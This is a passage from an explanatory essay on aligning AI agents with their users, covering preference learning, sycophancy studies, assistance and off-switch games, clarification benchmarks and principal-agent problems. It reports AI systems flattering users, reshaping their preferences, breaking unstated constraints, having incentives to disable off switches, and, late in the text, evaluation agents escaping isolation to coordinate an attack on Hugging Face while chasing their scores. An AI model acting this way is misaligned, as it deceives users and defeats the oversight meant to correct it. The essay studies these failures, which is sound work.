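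There is a good case for a short delay, on grounds of both soft and weak paternalism. Waiting a day costs Ana about $16 in premiums. Cancelling by mistake could cost her far more, since Americans who drop a policy voluntarily must generally wait for the next enrolment period to buy another on the public marketplace. An agent can therefore reasonably insist that she see the $350 price before it cancels the policy. Once she has seen the price and repeated the request, this justification no longer applies.

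To go further, the agent would have to be right about Ana's life, and it often lacks the decisive fact. She may have just joined her partner's policy, which would explain the request better than recklessness does. A developer that trains this misjudgement into a model harms everyone who uses it, whereas a human adviser who makes it harms one client. The exception is a user who seems unable to decide, for example in the despair described earlier. The agent may then decline to help and urge her to talk to somebody, but it should still tell her that the policy remains in force, because if it lies, she can't correct it.

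### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of this discussion starts from the wrong view of alignment. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, on which an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. In the usual technical form of this approach, the agent learns a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a single number, and then maximises the total.

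Their first argument is that preferences aren't basic. People construct them from reasons and values, so an agent that copies the preference without the reason has no basis for deciding what to do when circumstances change. Their second argument is that preferences can be incomplete. Ana may be unable to rank two options, the security of having insurance and giving the money to a brother in trouble, but scoring each with a single number forces a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such numbers for narrow tasks like grocery shopping or travel planning, where people readily trade quality against cost. They doubt that the numbers will work for an assistant that helps across a person's whole life.

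Letting the reward depend on the context doesn't solve the problem. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $c_t$ is the context, such as the user's current instruction, the agent's total is

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t).$$

This total rises when the agent does its task well, but also when the user gives it an easier task. The agent therefore has an incentive to steer its user towards requests it can easily satisfy. An insurance agent might find clients who ask it to cancel things much easier to please than clients who ask it to dispute a bill.

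Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences with standards that fit the agent's role. A narrow system should meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know the best option. It respects the person's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people. In Ana's case, it would set out the costs, ask whether she has other cover, and leave the decision to her. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and allows that standards suited to a role may, in some circumstances, override preferences.

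Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already work this way without admitting it. When companies pay people to compare a model's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one the rater would enjoy, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard.

A standard of good assistance doesn't determine whether an agent should book an aisle or a window seat. Two excellent assistants with different clients will do different things all day because their clients want different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that systems built to such a standard must still learn each user's preferences, which they treat as a separate matter from learning how to assist. The assistant's role therefore governs how an agent handles preferences, but those preferences still determine most of what the agent does.

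A defender of preferences can ask where the standards get their authority. If assistants should be honest and unmanipulative because people would, on reflection, want them to be, then the standards are themselves informed preferences about assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have all relevant stakeholders negotiate the standards, so Ana may be subject to one she would have voted against. The defender's reply is strong, but it relies on much of the opposing view, since preferences about how an assistant should behave are very different from a score for it to maximise. The critique of preferences succeeds against maximising such a score across a person's whole life, but it doesn't show that an agent could serve Ana without finding out what she wants.

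### Agents that change what their users want

Preferences also change, and an agent that someone uses every day can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than urging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied, but in a condition that would have horrified her at the start.

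To show why this pays, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of sequential decisions. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person judges each step by the reward function $R_{\theta_t}$ that goes with that state. An agent that tries to please the person at every moment for $H$ steps maximises

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(x_t),$$

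where $x_t$ stands for what happens at step $t$, meaning the agent's action and the change it makes in the world. In their example, the agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further dose at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, steady exposure earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

which is positive from the third step onwards and reaches 800 after ten. The agent needs no wish to manipulate anybody. Bob's later approval simply outweighs his earlier objection, and the agent produced that approval itself.

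Changing whose judgement counts only moves the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so influence has free rein |
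| Initial reward | The person at the start | The agent may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | The agent gives up on helping them develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person at the very next step | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
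| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

An agent can make its user miserable by following the initial-reward objective, even though this objective looks the safest because an agent that ignores future preferences seems to have no reason to alter them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An agent that serves only his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable and no longer wants to be a poet.

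Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a course of action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI, and then looks for the best of the permitted options. This protects Bob, but it would also stop an agent from teaching somebody who might come to resent the lessons. The examples are small and artificial, and they assume that the agent knows exactly how people's preferences work. They show that each objective fails somewhere even under these ideal conditions, but they can't show how often agents reshape their users.

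Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that influence is unavoidable and try to regulate it. They argue that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with the world, and that these preferences form layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. An agent may still try to improve a person's wellbeing, but only within five limits. It should keep the layers from working against each other, act so that the person endorses the course of events when looking back, avoid changing their preferences too much or too fast, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

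The limit on influence shows how this might work. Let $\Delta_\theta(t)$ be the distance between the preferences that a person would be expected to have at time $t$ with the agent and with some baseline, such as no agent or a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran then require

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t,$$

where $B$ is a budget for total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the shift at any one time. Applied to Bob, a tight cap would stop the agent from converting him in a single step.

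The endorsement requirement is weaker than it looks, because the agent has already influenced the person who judges in hindsight. Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses everything that happened to him, so the other limits have to protect him, but Kanwal and Tran do not specify the numbers and baselines on which those limits depend. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The paper presents a framework without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether an agent can measure a user's preferences well enough to stay within such a budget.

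### What happens when approval is the target

Developers have long trained language models on a form of approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final-reward objective, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The model can raise its score by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, cites earlier evidence that this kind of training often causes *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

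In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study of how sycophantic AI models affect their users. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. People who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were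 more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's stated intentions soon after the conversation, so the lasting harm is uncertain. The ratings are the more worrying result, because a developer that optimised for them would have chosen the sycophantic model, even though it left people less willing to repair their relationships.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects outside the laboratory in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. These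 rates are low and measure potential rather than confirmed harm, but a service with millions of daily conversations would still have thousands of such conversations a day.

Users gave these conversations higher approval than others. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had acted on the model's value judgements, or had sent messages it wrote and regretted them. But it stayed high among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, which is roughly Bob's situation. This limits what a developer can learn from asking users whether they are happy. Both studies concern conversation, where the user still has to act, whereas an agent that flattered Ana's plan to cancel could also carry it out.

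One possible remedy is to collect people's reasons along with their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask for clarification, and a rater prefers the longer one. The rater found the shorter answer snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English, but a researcher who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater likes detail.

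Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such written reasons into general principles, grouped similar ones together, and kept those that best predicted the raters' choices. They added principles drawn from what people in another survey had written about how AI should behave. They then compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an older method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. But another 50 people, who judged the principles one at a time, showed no significant preference for either method's principles and rated the older method's as somewhat fairer.

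The researchers also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They judged that 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new list contained harmful or violent suggestions, against 37% for the other model. The study can't separate the effect of the raters' reasons from the effect of asking people directly what they care about, because half of the new list came from general statements of value, which mentioned safety and fairness far more often than the reasons did. It also produces principles for a whole population, while Ana's agent needs to know why she is cancelling, which it can find out with one question. If her partner's policy now covers her, the agent should simply cancel.

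## What should the agent do when it is unsure what the user wants?

Ana's agent could learn why she wants to cancel her health insurance by asking her one question. But an agent that asked about every request would save her little work, so it needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. Researchers study this decision with a mathematical model called the *assistance game*, which also provides a formal definition of user alignment.

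### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a machine that are on the same side. With the person as user and the machine as agent, it has these parts:

- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the user and another set $a^A$ for the agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
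- a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the user wants and which only the user knows;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- starting probabilities for the state and for $\theta$, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Both players try to make the same quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right].$$

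The agent's reward is the user's utility, so the agent does well only if the user does. But the agent doesn't take on the user's tastes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. In Christiano's terms, the agent tries from the start to do what the user wants, but it doesn't know $\theta$.

The agent learns about $\theta$ from what the user does. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each possible $\theta$ at time $t$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

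$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta),$$

where $\pi^H$ is its model of how a user with a given $\theta$ would behave. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a traveller cares only about price or also cares about sleep. It shows a cheap itinerary with a long layover, and the traveller closes it. If a price-minded traveller would do that 20% of the time and a sleep-minded one 80% of the time, the agent's belief that sleep matters rises from 50% to 80%.

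When the user and the agent both act optimally, the user may teach the agent what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the person would get the most value from their own two items by making two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An agent that assumed the user chose every action only for its immediate value would misunderstand a user who was trying to teach it.

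The best pair of strategies depends on the two players having somehow agreed on what each action means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses this gap by presenting efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions.

### Acting or asking

Suppose that cancelling the policy is worth +10 to Ana if her partner's insurance covers her and −12 if it doesn't, and that the agent puts the chance of cover at 0.6. Leaving the policy alone is worth 0. If the agent cancels at once, the expected utility is

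$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2.$$

Suppose the agent asks first, and the interruption reduces the benefit to Ana by 1. If she always judges correctly, she lets it cancel only when she has other cover, so asking has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$. Asking is worth the interruption because it prevents the cancellations that would hurt her.

But Ana might be wrong. Perhaps her partner never finished the enrolment form. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ in either case, asking is worth

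$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 12 - 1 = 5 - 10.8e.$$

The expected utility of asking is 3.92 at an error rate of 10% and 1.76 at 30%. Above about 35% it falls below 1.2, and the agent would do better to cancel without asking. This result is uncomfortable because the agent stops consulting Ana just when she is most confused. Requiring the agent to get approval for costly, irreversible actions would prevent that, but it would somewhat reduce expected utility if the agent's figures are right.

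Uncertainty alone doesn't justify asking a question. If Ana lost only 1 from a wrong cancellation, acting would be worth 5.6 and asking would still be worth 5, so the agent should act even though it would know no more about her cover. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people weigh questions this way too, so uncertainty matters most to them when a mistake would do a lot of harm.

The hardest number to supply is $e$. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, proves a similar theorem for cases where getting an answer carries a fixed penalty and the answer may be wrong, but warns that the theorem is not evidence of how accurate real answers are. The penalty for asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. If an agent searches for the missing fact itself, the person can give more attention to the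 other tasks. But if the agent has other work to do while it waits for a reply, asking right away becomes more attractive.

### The off switch and obedience

A user who can refuse a proposed action has a kind of off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent would have reason to leave that switch working. Their agent has three moves: it can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The action has utility $U$, which the agent doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

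$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of utility $U$. With Ana's numbers, perfect judgement and no cost for the question, $\Delta$ is $6 - 1.2 = 4.8$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad. A rational person stops only harmful actions, so an agent that is trying to help has no reason to disable the switch. The incentive disappears if the agent is certain of the action's value. An agent that is sure the cancellation is worth +10 learns nothing from Ana's refusal, and if it thinks she might refuse by mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

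Sometimes that is the right conclusion. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. For adults, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people seldom make mistakes when much is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, Ana would approve a good cancellation 88% of the time and a bad one 8% of the time, so asking would have a net value of about 3.9.

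Making an agent as uncertain as possible about what its user wants makes it less useful, even if it seems safer. An agent that learns little from what its user tells it will keep proposing the wrong things, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent's uncertainty should match the evidence.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument from one decision to a long series of orders. It compares an agent that always obeys with one that infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and acts on its best estimate. If its model is correct, the agent that infers does at least as well on average, and full obedience is optimal only if the person is rational. For example, an agent that has booked nineteen morning flights for someone who hates evenings could recognise "7 pm" as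 a slip for "7 am", while an obedient agent would book the evening flight. Inference has a larger advantage over obedience when the person often errs, but the agent also takes longer to learn what such a person wants.

This result is about a user's average reward, and the user may want more than that. Someone who wants control may prefer an agent that asks "Did you mean 7 am?" to one that silently corrects the time, even if the corrections are nearly always right. In Milli's model the agent can only follow an order or depart from it, so it can't ask the user, which would usually be best.

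### When the agent has the wrong model

All these results depend on the agent's beliefs being roughly correct. Suppose the true chance that Ana has other cover is 60%, but her agent puts it at 95%. The agent calculates an expected utility of 8.9 for cancelling and 8.5 for asking, so it cancels. At the true odds, cancelling gives Ana 3.8 less expected utility than asking. Because the agent never asks, it is also slow to discover that it was overconfident.

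Leaving out something the user cares about is worse than including something irrelevant. Milli and colleagues simulated agents whose models lacked some features that mattered to the person. These agents disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than an agent that simply obeyed. For example, if an agent's model of a traveller includes price and time but not the airline they have sworn never to use again, their refusal of a cheap, well-timed flight on that airline looks like a mistake to the agent. Agents whose models had irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

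Milli and colleagues suggest that the agent test its model by obeying its first orders without exception and checking how well the model explains them. If the model often can't explain them, it is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. The researchers also find that one simple method of inference leads to the same actions even when the agent misjudges how error-prone the person is. This result applies only to people whose errors follow the formula above, and real people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a transfer takes.

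Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a safety mechanism shouldn't depend on a correct model. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command, even though an off switch is meant to deal with such errors. Carey would rather rely on a weaker assumption, for example that one small, verified module works. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the case for uncertainty by proving that an agent without it will disable its off switch when the person is imperfectly rational. But the proof assumes that the agent's starting beliefs are common knowledge, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice. A developer can use both ideas by giving the agent a stop command that works whatever it believes and using an assistance game for its other decisions.

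Users also see only part of what their agents see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes the assumption that the person knows everything relevant, and lets each side have private information. A hotel booking shows why this matters. Suppose the agent knows whether a room is refundable, the user knows whether her trip is certain, and the four combinations are equally likely. Booking the room has these utilities:

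| | Trip is certain | Trip may fall through |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable room | −1 | +4 |
| Nonrefundable room | +6 | −10 |

If the agent always asks only "Book the hotel?", a user with firm plans should say yes and a user with uncertain plans should say no, for an average result of 1.25. If the agent books refundable rooms without asking and asks only about nonrefundable ones, the average is 2.25. The agent therefore serves the user better by sometimes not asking, even though she is perfectly rational and would have refused some of those bookings. But here the agent does better still by always asking and stating the refund terms, because she can then approve only the two good combinations of plans and terms, which raises the average to 2.5.

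The assumption that the user has one fixed $\theta$ and knows it is harder to repair. Since preferences can change and be incomplete, a developer might let $\theta$ stand only for what someone wants from a single task. But people may not know even that. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to add a module that retries payments because the checkout keeps timing out. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. Asking the owner might not help, because the owner doesn't know that the payments went through.

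In 100 coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project. The researchers then built 64 tasks of this kind with simulated users. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. An agent in an assistance game can learn from logs as well as from its user, but many of the models failed because they never opened the decisive record or ignored evidence already on the screen.

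### Putting the game into practice

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because an agent has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that people are rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) took on a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while games in earlier work had fewer than 20. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the agent's uncertainty.

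In one experiment, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant watches, predicts both the finished house and the person's next move, and searches ahead for helpful actions. A standard learning method that tried to do all of this at once learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it lost reward for them.

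The new assistant worked much better than one trained to imitate a human helper. With a simulated builder, it placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitator placed about 3% and cut them only to 241. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of five. The new assistant scored 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed that the new assistant removed similar misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a complicated goal by watching. But each person had one fixed goal and knew it because of the blueprint, and a wrong block is easy to remove.

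*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language models. The agent writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then considers the likely answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after each one, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

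The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who avoids dairy milk but hasn't mentioned it. The agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied around six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, it asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt like this, and generally asked less as they spent more effort on reasoning. The method still left more than two fifths of preferences unmet, and it looks only one question ahead. The simulated users were also language models, which answer more patiently than most people do.

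### Do today's agents ask?

Most agents on the market don't make this calculation explicitly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when instructions have gaps. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing in the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. The study covered 20,160 runs, using five models in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context.

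| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

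The last row is the most worrying for users. Agents with no stated constraints finished as many tasks as agents with full instructions, but in every task they finished, they broke a rule the user would have wanted them to follow. The test is harsh because nobody had told them the rule. But a user who sees only the finished work has no sign that anything went wrong, whereas an unclear goal usually leaves the task visibly unfinished.

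Agents that asked for clarification in these runs got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how full answers would have changed the success rate. It would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. How often agents asked also depended on the harness, not just the model. They asked in 26.6% of runs with missing information in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

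*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that agents made changes before asking in 38.8% of 495 runs with ambiguous requests. On clear tasks, 2.6% to 17.3% of runs ended in a needless question, depending on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) finds that a question about the goal helps only in roughly the first tenth of the work, while a question about inputs can still help until about halfway. In 300 sessions where models chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked.

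Simply prompting an agent to ask for clarification doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a better prompt raised a score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

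Agents also struggle to use the answers they get. *FinInteract* (2026) tested 16 models on ambiguous questions about financial reports, and 11 did no better when they could ask the user. Forcing them through four rounds of questions lowered their accuracy. But accuracy rose to between 93% and 95% when the models were given the missing context directly. The models could therefore do the work, and they recognised the ambiguity, but they failed to apply the clarified meaning in their answers. The acting-or-asking calculation allows for mistakes by Ana but assumes that her agent will act correctly on what she tells it.

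Results for coding agents are more encouraging. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that interacting with the user improved performance on incomplete requests by up to 74%, although models had trouble telling which requests were incomplete. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user reveals requirements gradually and criticises the work, leading models recovered most of what the user wanted. Their remaining failures were more often bugs and forgotten requirements. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that extra questions can waste a user's effort without improving the result, partly because they add irrelevant information to the agent's context.

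### Increasing the user's options instead

An agent could also avoid guessing the user's goal and try to leave the user able to reach many goals. This approach aims at *empowerment*, which researchers usually measure as the information that a person's actions carry about what happens next:

$$I(a^H; s^{+} \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s^{+}$ a later one. If someone can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, and chooses among them equally often, their empowerment is 3 bits. If half of those outcomes become impossible, it falls to 2.

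*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes a programmer's code. The assistant writes the predictable parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer. In training, a language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant learns to write the longest one whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces of code have likelihoods of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three have a combined likelihood of about 85%, but adding the fourth would lower it to 42%, so the assistant stops after the third and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

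This approach removes one source of error, since an agent that never infers a goal can't act on the wrong one, but it still needs a good model of what people find predictable. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) formally connects empowerment to the hidden reward of an assistance game. The argument still relies on some assumptions about people's goals, because it assumes a range of tasks the person might have and that the person pursues them roughly rationally.

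Empowerment suits drafting and preparation better than making commitments. A traveller who wants to reach Washington must eventually buy one ticket, which rules out most other plans for that day. An agent that valued only keeping options open would have a reason to keep putting off the purchase. It would also give no extra weight to the options the traveller cares about.

An agent in an assistance game also keeps options open, but only when they are worth the price. Suppose a traveller can buy a nonrefundable ticket for $400 or a refundable one for $460. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of cancellation is above about 13%. Below that, the agent should buy the nonrefundable ticket, unless the traveller would pay extra to avoid the risk of losing $400.

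## Whom else does the agent answer to?

The airline also has a stake in whether the traveller buys the $400 nonrefundable ticket or the $460 refundable one. If the traveller has a 5% chance of cancelling and getting a refund, the refundable ticket costs them $437 on average. An agent that considered only the traveller's average cost would therefore buy the nonrefundable ticket. But the airline earns $37 more on average from the refundable one, and it may also run the booking assistant. If the assistant recommends the refundable ticket, the traveller can't easily tell whose interests the recommendation serves.

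### Delegation when interests differ

This is the usual kind of principal-agent problem, in which the two sides may have different aims and the agent tends to know more. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists three ways in which the principal may know too little. A traveller can't fully judge a human travel agent's skill or character before hiring them (*hidden information*). Later, the traveller can't see whether the agent compared thirty fares or took the first one (*hidden action*). And a traveller who finds out that the agent took the first fare may be unable to prove it to a court.

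A small calculation shows what hidden action costs. Suppose that a careful search costs the travel agent $10 worth of effort and raises the chance of finding a fare $100 cheaper from 30% to 70%. A flat fee gives the agent no reason to search. A bonus $b$, due only if the agent finds the cheaper fare, makes the search worthwhile when

$$0.7b - 10 \ge 0.3b, \quad\text{that is, when } b \ge 25.$$

With a $25 bonus and no other fee, the traveller can expect to keep $0.7 \times (100 - 25) = \$52.50$, compared with $30 from an agent who doesn't search. If they could watch the agent work, they would pay $10 for the search and expect to keep $60, so being unable to see what the agent does costs them $7.50.

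LaCroix points out that if a principal and an agent have the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that gets even an agent with different aims to act in the principal's interests. And an agent who shares all the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing when the two know different things. So in economics, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the principal-agent problem.

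Delegation and unequal information carry over to AI agents almost unchanged, but the $25 bonus does not, because a booking assistant has no use for money. Its developer shapes its conduct through training and its operator through instructions, and both are companies with ordinary commercial interests. A traveller who uses an airline's assistant therefore relies on the airline, which relies on the developer, and neither the traveller nor the airline can see everything done by the company they rely on.

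### Does an AI agent have aims of its own?

According to LaCroix, an AI agent, unlike a human agent, has no inherent values, because people program what it optimises. Its aims can conflict with ours only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. LaCroix therefore describes misalignment along three axes: how well the system's objective captures the principal's real goal, how much the principal can observe and verify, and whose goals count. An agent might have exactly the right objective and still fail because nobody could check its output. It might also work openly and almost perfectly for one group at another's expense.

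The claim about values is plausible for an untrained program, but users deal only with trained agents. Developers write the reward, but it doesn't fully determine what a model learns. For example, *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model on collective rewards and tested its smaller version at successive stages. One test was a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can take a smaller guaranteed payoff instead. The share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of rounds in which the group coordinated fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

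In another test, eight agents in two groups divided up tokens. Later in training, they used far fewer tokens to spite the other group. They also kept between 47% and 58% for themselves, up from 20%, gave more to their own team, and never put more than 1% into the pool that would have benefited all eight. In their written reasoning in the stag hunt, the agents cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often than before, but they didn't mention self-interest any more often.

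LaCroix could reply that the collective reward was simply a poor specification, and that cautious play earned more of it in training. The same reply could be made about a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had given them that aim, but it is an unsurprising result of training that rewards high scores.

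Even if every unintended aim comes from a badly chosen reward, the aim remains after training and can show up in situations the developer never considered. That makes an AI agent more like a hired human than LaCroix's contrast suggests, and it means that developers face hidden information about their own models. LaCroix's framework can accommodate this on the information axis, so the findings count against the remark about inherent values but not the rest of the account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or accumulate computing power, data and credentials as goals in their own right. This rule would have little point if models had only the aims that people deliberately gave them.

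### How developers rank the principals

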